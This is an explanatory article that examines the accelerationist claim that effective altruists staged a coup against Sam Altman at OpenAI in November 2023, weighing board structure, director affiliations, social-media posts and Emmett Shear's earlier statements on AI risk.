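# The accelerationist claim that effective altruists staged a coup at OpenAI in November 2023

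## Before November 2023: the two movements and the OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been candid with them but gave no details. Supporters of a movement called effective accelerationism soon argued on X (formerly Twitter) that directors linked to a rival movement, effective altruism, had seized control of the company to slow the development of AI, and that the complaint about candour was a pretext. Altman returned to his job within five days, but this coup account persisted after the crisis and spread to the press. In 2026 people involved in the firing testified about it under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

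The four directors who voted to remove Altman were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The claim that they staged a coup depends partly on who they were and what powers they held, and most of that was on record before the vote.

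### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement whose members want technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible and oppose efforts to slow it. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) traced the movement's ideas to the British philosopher Nick Land and described the belief that grew out of them, that people should exploit innovation and capitalism as fully as possible to bring about radical social change, even if this undermines social stability now. The name is a play on "effective altruism", so the two movements were at odds from the start.

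The movement's best-known voice in 2023 was the account "Beff Jezos". Guillaume Verdon ran it. He is a theoretical physicist who had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's experimental laboratory, before he founded Extropic, a computing start-up. Verdon began e/acc as a cultural counterforce to what Lonsdale, in the admiring podcast interview *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, called the "degrowth and doomer movements". A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. A "decel", or decelerationist, is anyone who wants AI slowed, and Fortune (2023) noted that people who wanted this for safety's sake were a favourite target. Few readers knew who Beff Jezos was during the OpenAI crisis, as Forbes did not name Verdon until 1 December 2023, two weeks after the firing.

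By then, according to *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called the BasedBeffJezos account a "patron saint of techno-optimism", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had called its owner "brother". Several dozen other prominent people in Silicon Valley had begun to align themselves with the movement. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, observed that some of them added "e/acc" to their display names in solidarity. It also found the movement vaguer about its aims than about its enemies, chiefly the field of AI safety and effective altruism.

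Andreessen had set out his own position in October 2023 in a "techno-optimist manifesto" of about 5,200 words in 15 sections. It opens with the sentence "We are being lied to", referring to claims that technology takes jobs, lowers wages and degrades society. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms, and his manifesto brought money and standing to views that had until then come mostly from anonymous accounts. That same month the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein called the wider outlook "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", arguing that its contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of e/acc, though. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates its entry into the mainstream to the OpenAI crisis.

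Altman was an awkward hero for this movement. He had joked with Beff Jezos on Twitter, and OpenAI had set off the AI boom under his leadership. But in May 2023 he had joined hundreds of researchers and other prominent figures in signing a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then tries to do it. It grew up around two British organisations, Giving What We Can, which focused on donations, and 80,000 Hours, which focused on careers. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts that in October 2011 Will MacAskill, who co-founded both and was a doctoral student at Oxford at the time, emailed the 80,000 Hours team to ask for a better name for people like themselves. He wrote that the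 working term was "do-gooder", "and it sucks". In February 2012 MacAskill and three others launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, which took in both groups. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history, describes how a movement that had marketed itself through evidence-based charities for the world's poor turned towards the dangers of AI.

The turn to AI followed from how EA funders choose causes. They look for ones that others neglect, since a given sum should do more good where little has been spent. In the early 2010s, the long-term consequences of AI were among the most neglected. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes the worry that progress in AI might start to compound and produce a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, before anyone had prepared for it. If that was even moderately likely, work on it might do more good than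 almost anything else a donor could fund. Many people reject the premise, but those who accepted it acted on it well before chatbots made AI a public concern. The biggest funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy, an EA-aligned foundation whose money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's other famous donor, ruined its reputation. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, he said he was making a fortune to give it away, and he defrauded his customers of billions of dollars. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him in early November 2023, as Gulf Times noted, about two weeks before OpenAI's board acted. The scandal also reflected on the movement's own conduct, because some of its members had raised concerns about him years earlier. In April 2018, EA-aligned employees tried to force him out of his trading firm, Alameda Research,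 over dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. When they failed, they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was a trustee of the American branch. He kept that seat until 2019. By the autumn of 2023, "effective altruist" had become an insult, and Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*, written shortly before the firing, summed up the movement as a plan for well-meaning people to get extremely rich and donate the money.

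### A charity in control of a company

When Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in 2015, they considered a government project and an ordinary start-up before settling on a nonprofit. They did not want a single for-profit company to own artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology they hoped to build. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation commits it to charitable purposes and rules out private gain.

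OpenAI did not raise enough money from donations. It says it received only about $130 million of the $1 billion that its founders and their friends pledged, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In 2019 it therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary, whose investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, with anything above that cap going to the nonprofit. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) explains that the board ran the nonprofit, which wholly owned a management company, which in turn controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Microsoft, which had invested more than $10 billion, held a minority economic interest in that business and had no board seat.

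OpenAI disclosed this to investors. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated April of that year, states on its first page, under the heading "Important", that the duty to the mission of safe AGI that benefits all of humanity takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit, and that the company may never make one. The directors represented "humanity", in the language of OpenAI's charter, and the board alone would decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. Less than two months before the firing, Platformer's editor asked Toner on a conference stage whether she would really use the board's power to halt work on AGI, and she demurred.

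If the directors had fired Altman only because they thought he was moving too fast, they might have been foolish, and investors would have had reason to be furious, but the board would have been using a power that OpenAI had advertised. The claim that the directors lied about their reason is the part of the coup account that would be misconduct.

OpenAI's bylaws made it simple to remove a director. OpenAI adopted them in January 2016 and attached them to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) when it registered as a charity in California. Under the bylaws, the directors were the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove a director. They could do so at any time, with or without cause. They didn't need a meeting or prior notice if enough of them signed written consents. The number required was the same as for a vote at a meeting where every member attended and voted,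 which on a board of six is four.

Dismissing Altman as chief executive was separate from removing him as a director. The board could dismiss an officer with or without cause, but it could act by written consent only if every director agreed. Otherwise it had to meet, after giving each director 48 hours' notice. To avoid warning Altman, four directors could first sign consents removing him and his ally Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, from the board. As the only directors left, they could then dismiss him unanimously. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman had not known the meeting to fire Altman would take place, which is hard to reconcile with two days' notice.

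The 2016 text limits the board to seven directors, and OpenAI later had as many as nine, so the members must have amended at least that clause, probably by 2023. The majority rule seems to have stayed in force. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), drawing on an expert's analysis for Musk's lawsuit, reports that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive until October 2025. Since then, firing the chief executive has required the votes of two thirds of the for-profit's non-employee directors.

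### How nine directors became six

The fullest chronology of the board is *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, a blog post that Loeber assembled from tax filings and archived web pages the day after the firing. At the start of 2023 OpenAI had nine directors, and three of them left within about six months.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, announced in March that he was leaving the board. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, because his venture firm was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools and he had co-founded Inflection AI, which was building similar technology (Dastin, *OpenAI's long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board*, Reuters). Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) reported that Altman had insisted he go. Shivon Zilis, a director of Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink and the mother of two of his children,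 resigned on 23 March without giving a reason. A reader's comment under Loeber's post links her exit to Musk's public attacks on OpenAI, which had begun by then. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left on 13 July to run for president, a campaign he ended in October.

OpenAI did not replace the directors who had left, so the board was down to three insiders (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three independent directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarised New York Times reporting that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should fill the empty seats.

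Loeber argued that the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three directors who left had stayed. One more director might have talked the four who fired Altman out of it, but could not have outvoted them, because four is also a majority of seven. Blocking them would have taken at least two of the departed directors, both loyal to Altman, because a majority of eight is five. Effective altruists also do not seem to have caused the board to shrink. One director left to seek political office, another probably because of Musk, and the third because Altman insisted.

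### Which directors were effective altruists

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He left in the autumn of 2021, citing a conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a rival AI company, with her brother Dario. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her as his successor, and called her seat "bought-and-paid-for". The same reader disputed this, saying that the arrangement with Open Philanthropy had run for only three years and had long since lapsed. If so, Karnofsky could have proposed Toner but had no power to appoint her, and Open Philanthropy had no control over the seat in 2023.

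Her own ties to the movement are clear. DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) notes that she once led the EA group in Melbourne. In 2020 she wrote for an EA website about staying motivated despite the world's problems, and she has given several talks at EA conferences. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion piece that endorses the coup account, puts Open Philanthropy's funding for her employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at nearly $100 million.

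McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity that houses the Centre for Effective Altruism. She and Toner also served together on the six-member advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy. One of the advisory board's members was an Open Philanthropy employee. Loeber thought it improper for two of OpenAI's six directors to be so close to one "ideological organization", because their votes would be predictable. A commenter under his post objected to the word "ideological".

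There is little evidence tying D'Angelo to effective altruism. Semafor counted him, with Toner and McCauley, among three directors with "deep ties" to the movement, because he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and voiced similar concerns about AI. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, disputed this in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. None of the long-standing effective altruists he asked considered D'Angelo one of them. Lovely also searched the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Mentions are a crude measure, since people discuss outsiders too, but someone with deep ties to the movement would surely have come up at least once. Loeber had a different worry about D'Angelo, who had a commercial conflict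 of interest because he was building Poe, a chatbot platform that partly relied on OpenAI's products and partly competed with them.

Semafor described Sutskever more cautiously, saying his views on AI were "generally sympathetic to EA". He certainly feared what advanced AI might do. The Daily Beast's article repeats The Atlantic's story that he commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, and set it on fire. Lovely answered that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had also worried about intelligent machines, and nobody calls them EA sympathisers.

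An OpenAI spokesman told the technology site VentureBeat, "None of our board members are effective altruists." The AI Daily Brief (2023) shows that VentureBeat's reporter was promoting her article on 13 November, four days before the firing. Gizmodo mocked the denial at once, citing Toner's blog post and McCauley's seat, and Lovely was ruder about it. Gizmodo also teased Altman about old search results that linked his name to effective altruism. As a description of Toner and McCauley, the denial was false or close to it, whatever they called themselves. But OpenAI issued it while Altman still ran the company, before there was any firing to cover up. Bankman-Fried had been convicted less than two weeks earlier, so a press office would have had an obvious reason to want distance from effective altruism.

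Published counts of the directors with links to effective altruism therefore ranged from zero to all four who voted for the removal. The Daily Beast's article reached four by including "tacit" links. The best-supported number is two. When the news broke, a commenter in the EA Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* also counted two, naming only Toner and McCauley.

### Four votes out of six

Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes, and neither Altman nor Brockman was going to vote for it. Toner and McCauley therefore needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo, and either man could have stopped the removal by declining to sign. A formal meeting would not have helped the two women, because the bylaws required a majority of the directors in office to be present before the board could act. Even the three votes in Semafor's count would have failed, because three out of six is a tie.

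A defender of the coup account can reply that two people who vote together carry more weight on a board of six than on a board of nine, and that the two effective altruists may have persuaded the others. That is possible, but it needs evidence. The two other members they would have had to persuade were a co-founder who had worked with Altman for eight years and the chief executive of an established company. Lovely asked whether the two effective altruists were supposed to have "somehow" infected the rest.

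Another defence, made in the Daily Beast's article, is based on belief instead of EA membership. It holds that all four directors thought superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. By that test, Sutskever counts even without EA credentials. But so does Altman, who signed the extinction statement, and a belief held on both sides of the vote cannot by itself explain why four directors wanted him gone. Toner's explanation, which Fortune (2024) reported six months later, was that all four had stopped believing what Altman told them.

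## 17 to 19 November 2023: the firing and the first accelerationist explanations on X

Around midday in California on Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The directors gave their reasons in two sentences. After "a deliberative review process", they had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered them in their duties, and they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. They gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated and did not describe the review.

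Most of the announcement dealt with the succession. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company while the board looked for a permanent replacement. Brockman would lose the chairmanship and keep his job, but he resigned soon afterwards. The board also repeated OpenAI's mission and said that its independent members held no shares. Readers who already suspected a dispute over safety could take these lines as a hint, but a charity's board might write the same when dismissing anyone. In *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, the EA Forum thread that opened that afternoon, one participant noted that directors could appeal to the mission whether they wanted more caution or wanted AI released faster and more openly.

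### What the board left unsaid

The Associated Press (2023) asked a company spokesperson what the lack of candour was about and got no immediate reply. At a hastily called meeting on Friday, OpenAI employees asked Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". The news site The Information obtained a transcript, and Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, a digest of the first day's coverage, reproduced his answers. "You can call it this way," Sutskever said. He said he understood why people chose the word but disagreed with it, because the board had been "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". When someone asked whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that the process was not ideal. He did not explain in either answer what Altman had been less than candid about.

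On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent the staff a memo, which Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed in full. He wrote that after "multiple conversations with the board" he could say "definitively" that the board's decision to fire Altman was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

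Lightcap was not a neutral witness, and he told the staff that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that he shared their concerns about how the board had handled it. But he had spoken to the directors, which hardly anyone posting about them on X had done. His description also matches theirs in milder language, since "a breakdown in communication" is roughly how being "not consistently candid" would look to a colleague of Altman's. The word "safety" in his list is harder to interpret. It could mean that the board had no quarrel with Altman over safety, or only that no particular safety lapse had set off the firing, which would leave room for a wider disagreement about how fast OpenAI should move.

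The memo probably made the speculation worse. Lightcap denied that there was a serious scandal, which some people had assumed the board was hiding, but he offered little other explanation. One participant in the EA Forum thread had expected embezzlement or something similar, and decided after reading the memo that the board had "made a huge mess of things". Others looked for a reason that Lightcap had not ruled out, and some seized on a remark Altman had made at a business summit the day before the firing. He had said that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed forward "the frontier of discovery", most recently in the past couple of weeks. This led to a rumour that the company had made a secret breakthrough and that Sutskever had panicked. The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) called the directors' reasons "unclear" and repeated two other rumours,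 about Altman's side projects and the speed of his commercial plans.

The directors next gave their reasons on Sunday night, in a memo to staff that all four signed and The New York Times saw. They stood by the decision and wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They had made the same complaint on Friday, and again they gave no example. The memo also named Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive.

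### Kara Swisher's sources

Kara Swisher, a journalist with long-standing contacts among Silicon Valley executives, posted reporting from her sources on Friday night. As reproduced by Slashdot, she wrote that "the profit direction of the company under Altman" and a speed of development that "could be seen as too risky" had been at odds with a nonprofit side "dedicated to more safety and caution". Her sources described OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, where Altman had presented consumer products, as an "inflection moment of Altman pushing too far, too fast". One person on Altman's side called the firing a coup, while another source called it the right move.

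Swisher's post was the most direct evidence published that weekend of a dispute over speed, but her sources were anonymous and at least one belonged to the losing side. They described two camps within the company but did not explain why the four board members voted as they did. In another post, Swisher put Sutskever "at the center of this" and described growing tension between him and Altman and Brockman "over role and influence", which is a different kind of dispute. Ars Technica's insiders also described a power play, and blamed Altman's management style and appetite for publicity. None of these accounts mentioned effective altruism.

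The first resignations also did not fit well with a contest between caution and profit. Three researchers loyal to Altman resigned on Friday in response to the news. One of them, Aleksander Madry, led the team that assessed risks from OpenAI's models. He had not held the post for long, but his resignation would still be surprising if the safety camp had just won.

After Altman's return, Swisher backed away from the idea of two camps. She told CNN that the contrast between people who wanted to go faster and people who wanted guardrails was "a false dichotomy", because Altman talked about AI's problems more than most technology executives did. Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?* reported the remark. By then, her Friday posts had already shaped the speculation on X.

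People were also calling the firing a coup before anyone blamed effective altruists for it. Swisher called it a "badly managed coup de Sam". Ron Conway, one of Silicon Valley's best-known early-stage investors, posted on Friday that it looked like "a Board coup" of a kind not seen since Apple's directors pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985, and called it shocking and irresponsible. Conway objected to the treatment of Altman, Brockman and the people who built OpenAI's products. He didn't mention the directors' philosophy, but others on X used it to explain the firing.

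### The posts

Accelerationists quickly treated the firing as part of a larger conflict. According to The Independent, about eight hours after the announcement, a young AI entrepreneur, Christian Lewis, blamed doomers and told his followers, "We really are at war now." At that point, the only public information was OpenAI's announcement and a few hours of leaks.

On Saturday afternoon, Marc Andreessen posted a single word, "E/acc!", and expressed the rest of his view by reposting other people. Lichtenberg, who reviewed Andreessen's activity for Fortune on Sunday, traced one of the shared threads to Matt Parlmer, founder of the Michigan company General Fabrication. Parlmer wrote to "Doomer people", "I hope you all recognize that you shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt", and predicted that everybody was now ready to "bounce you out of polite sane person company for quite some time".

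Parlmer had accused the doomers of a stunt. Guillaume Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, replied with a claim of long-term conspiracy. "This was always their plan," he wrote. "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He added that "they" had "spent their one shot" and that nobody would trust effective altruists and doomers again. He ended with advice for founders: "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined, anons." The advice was odd, because if the offence was packing a company's board with people who shared an ideology, Verdon was recommending that founders do the same with his own.

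Lichtenberg does not specify which post in the thread Andreessen shared, so it is unclear whether Andreessen endorsed the part about infiltration. But he gave the exchange an audience that neither Parlmer nor an anonymous account was likely to reach alone.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and an ally of Elon Musk, posted a list of demands over the same weekend. He wanted Altman to get his job back and "founders and investors who have skin in the game" to replace the board. He also wanted the nonprofit to become a "C-corp", an ordinary American company with shareholders, and Musk to receive shares for having put in "the first $40M+". Lichtenberg took the post as a sign that Silicon Valley was tired of doomers in general and nonprofits in particular. Sacks's words support only the part about nonprofits. He did not mention doomers, effective altruism or AI risk, and his demands did not depend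 on why the directors had fired Altman.

The investor Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, divided the people in the dispute into accelerators and decelerators, a scheme that could fit all of this. Daniel Miessler, who writes about security and technology, reported it on Monday 20 November in *Sam Altman Wants AGI as Fast as Possible* (Miessler, 2023). He had reservations about Srinivasan but thought the analysis "looks pretty good", and he used it to build the fullest version of the coup account from those first days.

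Miessler's theory was that powerful factions at OpenAI, drawn from effective altruism and the community concerned with existential risk, had worried for months about the pace of progress towards AGI, and that the products Altman announced on 6 November went too far for them. By then, several directors on "Team Sam" had left the board for unrelated reasons, so most of the remaining members were in what Miessler called "the Deceleration camp". In his account, new directors friendly to Altman would eventually have filled the empty seats, so the board fired him before that could happen.

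Miessler's version at least explains the timing, unlike explanations that simply blame doomers. He said that he had spoken to people close to the matter, and he rejected the rumour that OpenAI had already built AGI. Some of his evidence was poor, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of AI, had publicly denied ordering the directors to fire Altman, and Miessler thought it "tells us a lot" that he had needed to. The denial shows only that people had accused him. Miessler also called his theory a working one that "could still be wrong", and promised to add a note if it was. A note beneath the text clarifies that "as fast as possible" meant as fast as "safely" possible. With that change, Altman and the people who supposedly overthrew him disagree about how much speed is safe, a much narrower dispute than the title suggests.

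Musk, whom Lichtenberg counted as the doomers' most surprising leader, defended Sutskever on X. Morris (2023) collected his posts in *Elon Musk is enjoying changing the subject to OpenAI’s implosion*. "I am very worried," Musk wrote on Sunday. He said Sutskever "has a good moral compass and does not seek power" and would not have acted so drastically unless he thought it absolutely necessary. The next day he added that "all the money in the world won't matter if AI goes wrong". Musk had his own quarrel with Altman and had founded a competitor, xAI, so he was no more disinterested than Sacks. Like the accelerationists, he assumed that the danger of AI had something to do with the firing, but he had a higher opinion of Sutskever, whom he held responsible.

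By Saturday, Fortune (2023) was tracking reports that Altman's supporters were pressuring the board, that the directors were discussing his return with him, and that he and Brockman were pitching a new AI company to investors. Altman's future was still undecided, so anyone who persuaded employees and investors that fanatics had captured the board was also making the case for bringing him back. Some of the people spreading the accusation were campaigning for his return, though that doesn't make the accusation false.

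### How far the posts spread

Much of the crisis took place on X. Meyer (2023) wrote in Fortune that the technology industry had been watching the site closely for days, because the people involved kept posting news there before anyone could report it. A reader following Altman, Brockman or Swisher for information could easily come across posts by Andreessen and Beff Jezos.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people saw or believed the coup account that weekend. Lichtenberg called the sentiment "widespread" in Silicon Valley's posts but gave no counts of views or reposts. *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) analysed posts about the firing and rehiring on X and LinkedIn, but it examined how the industry pictures AI, which issues those pictures raise and how the industry deals with them, not how widely any one explanation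 spread. A participant in the EA Forum thread noted that posts by the AI researcher Nick Cammarata, who was complaining that effective altruism had harmed him and his friends, had reached 500,000 views. That figure suggests a large audience for attacks on the movement that week, but it doesn't show how many people thought the movement had taken over OpenAI.

Effective altruists noticed the hostility. An early comment in the thread warned that "tech-twitter" had "exploded", that EA looked bad, and that e/acc would soon be more than a "meme movement". The commenter admitted having no idea what had happened and expected clarification within days.

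### Who wanted to wait

The clearest calls for patience came from that thread. When one participant kept announcing conclusions and then withdrawing them, another replied that people were over-responding "when we basically have no good information". A third thought it premature to call the board irresponsible, since the directors might know things they could not yet share. Those who urged patience had an interest in doing so because their own movement was being accused, but they were right that people knew very little.

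Many effective altruists were also quick to judge the firing. One was glad of it, provided the board had acted because Altman was taking the company in an "unsafe" direction. Another called it a second Bankman-Fried affair, in which members of the movement had gained power over billions of dollars and used it irresponsibly. Accelerationists did not invent the idea that Altman had lost his job over safety. Some effective altruists, relying on the same leaks, also found it the natural guess.

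### Five claims

The coup account that came out of the weekend contains five claims, each of which could be true or false without settling all the others:

1. The directors acted as effective altruists.
2. They wanted to slow AI down.
3. Their statement about candour was a pretext.
4. The firing was the result of planned infiltration.
5. It was an illegitimate seizure of power.

The evidence that the directors acted as effective altruists (claim 1) consisted of affiliations, chiefly Toner's and McCauley's. A director who belongs to a movement may still dismiss a chief executive for the same reasons any other director would, and nobody that weekend produced a message, a witness or a remark by either woman to show that EA ideas had decided her vote. The little reporting available put Sutskever at the centre. Even Miessler, who believed the board was decelerationist, admitted that "exactly who,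 and how much" was unclear.

Claim 2, about slowing AI, had more evidence behind it. Besides Swisher's sources, The Information reported that the firing followed arguments among employees over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Sutskever helped to lead the company's team on controlling superintelligent systems, so a quarrel about pace was plausible in his case. Lightcap's memo counted against the claim, if "safety" in it meant what it appeared to mean. So did the choice of Murati, who ran the company's product work, as Altman's first replacement. D'Angelo had also recommended an article on the unintended consequences of trying to pause AI research, calling it "a pretty good articulation" of them in a public post on X on 17 September, which is not what one would expect from a decel.

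None of the posts that Lichtenberg quoted addressed the board's stated reason for the firing, that Altman had not been candid with it. Parlmer, Verdon and Sacks wrote as if the board had given no reason, and Miessler left it out of his ten steps. These omissions implied that the reason was a pretext (claim 3). The argument for this was that if Altman had misled the directors, they should have been able to name one occasion, and they did not. This was a fair objection, and it became harder to answer each day they said nothing. Still, their silence is weak evidence that they lied, because directors also keep quiet when they expect a lawsuit or want to protect the people who brought them complaints.

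It was also a strange pretext to choose. A participant in the EA Forum thread pointed out that a board that wants a harmless cover story usually cites a difference of vision. These directors publicly questioned the honesty of one of the best-connected people in Silicon Valley, which invited him to demand proof. They also had the power to dismiss him openly over the pace of development. Announcing that reason might have turned the employees and Microsoft against them at once, as a believer in the pretext can argue, but the vague announcement did so within a weekend anyway.

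Verdon offered no evidence for the planned infiltration (claim 4). He inferred a plan from the outcome. The closest support was Loeber's inference about Toner's seat, published on Saturday, which concerned one of six directors. Sutskever could not have infiltrated a company he had co-founded. A plan would also have had to get three other directors to leave the board, and Miessler, who was sympathetic to the rest of the coup account, thought they had left for unrelated reasons.

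Whether the firing was an illegitimate seizure of power (claim 5) depends on what "illegitimate" means. If it means unlawful, the accusers cited no rule that the directors had broken, and OpenAI's bylaws let four of them remove Altman. If it means high-handed, there was good evidence for the charge that weekend. The board had surprised both its own senior executives and Microsoft, and Sutskever admitted to the staff that the method was not ideal. A Slashdot reader responded to the talk of a coup by saying that dismissing chief executives is a board's job.

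Sacks had a third meaning in mind, that people without a financial stake should not control a company of that size. OpenAI's directors lacked a stake by design, and they had cited this in their favour in their announcement. Sacks was objecting to the nonprofit structure, which Musk had helped to create, and he proposed to correct what he saw as a mistake by giving Musk shares.

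## 19 to 22 November 2023: Emmett Shear and the backlash against his past statements

Altman returned to OpenAI's offices on Sunday 19 November, wearing a visitor's badge, at the invitation of Murati and other executives. The directors had already missed one 5 p.m. deadline to resign, on Saturday, and were about to miss another. *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (Mowshowitz, 2023) compiled the press reports as they came in. Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, thought the board had "massively botched" the firing. According to those reports, the directors had agreed in principle to step down, but the talks stuck on who would replace them and whether they had to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. Such a statement could have put them in legal difficulty, because they had publicly questioned his honesty two days earlier.

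That evening, Bloomberg reported that Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. Minutes later, as Fortune noted, The Information reported that Sutskever had told the staff that Altman would not return and that Emmett Shear would take over as interim chief executive. Murati had held the post for two days, and VentureBeat reported that she had allegedly sided with Altman during that time. If the directors wanted the firing to stand, they had to replace her, whatever they thought about the pace of AI. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at his company.

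Shear co-founded Twitch, the video game streaming site, and ran it until March 2023. Henshall (2023) writes in *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?* that Shear was in the first group of founders at Y Combinator, which Altman later headed, and became a part-time partner there in 2011. His career looked much like Altman's, and nothing in it connected him to effective altruism's charities and research institutes. But he had spent much of 2023 arguing about AI on X.

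### What Shear had said about AI

Shear posted more than 10,000 times in the year before his appointment, mostly in reply to other people. Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’* collected the posts about AI. On 19 April he mocked e/acc as a movement in denial about reality, whose members did whatever was "most convenient and self-enriching" and ignored the harm it might do. In June he praised Meta for staying out of the race to build the most advanced models, and said it was in many ways the only company that took AI safety "truly seriously". OpenAI was leading that race, so his praise implied criticism of the company he would soon run.

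Shear's best-known estimate of "p(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, comes from an interview on The Logan Bartlett podcast about four months before his appointment. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* quotes the passage at length. Shear said that Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks "we're all doomed for sure", and that he accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning but did not share his certainty. He put the probability between 5 and 50 per cent and called this range his "bid-ask spread", a trading term for the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. He said the range was so wide because he was very uncertain. In the same interview, according to Tech Newsday's *Twitch Co-Founder Emmett Shear Appointed as Interim CEO of OpenAI* (2023), he said that he generally opposed regulating technology but made an exception for this kind of intelligence, which he considered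 "intrinsically a dangerous thing".

Shear continued to make an exception for human-level AI. In July, when another user suggested that e/acc was turning into plain optimism about technology, he replied that he was a techno-optimist who also thought human-level AI might be "catastrophically dangerous". In August, after someone called doomerism "primitive", Shear answered that he was a doomer and also "e/acc on literally everything except the attempt to build a human level" AI. He compared AGI to a pit trap with spikes that people had to avoid on the way to progress.

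He stated his position on speed most precisely in September. If the current speed was 10, he wrote, a pause would mean 0, and he thought "we should aim for a 1-2 instead". Research would continue, unlike in a pause, but 80 to 90 per cent more slowly, so an accelerationist had little reason to find the distinction reassuring. Shear was apparently talking about the whole field, and he did not explain in the post how to measure its speed or reduce it.

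Another post, from a few months before his appointment, did him more damage. In it, Shear called the Nazis "very evil" but wrote that he would rather they ruled the world forever than "flip a coin on the end of all value". NBC News, in *New OpenAI CEO Emmett Shear has a freewheeling approach to social media*, traced the post to a discussion under a poll for people interested in AI. The discussion followed Shear's reply to the poll that people were "not nearly scared enough of getting paper clipped", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips turns everything, including people, into paper clips.

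Shear was ranking two catastrophes, and his podcast interview helps explain why he preferred a permanent Nazi victory to the coin flip. He said in it that a runaway AI threatened "all value in the light cone", meaning everywhere that anything starting from Earth could ever reach, and that it would also destroy any other species in its path. He compared it to a "universe-destroying bomb". If that is right, a permanent Nazi victory would ruin one planet, while the coin flip would risk every inhabited one. Many people would still choose the coin flip, since "forever" rules out any liberation. But Shear was not defending Nazi rule, since his argument depends on it being about the worst thing his readers could imagine.

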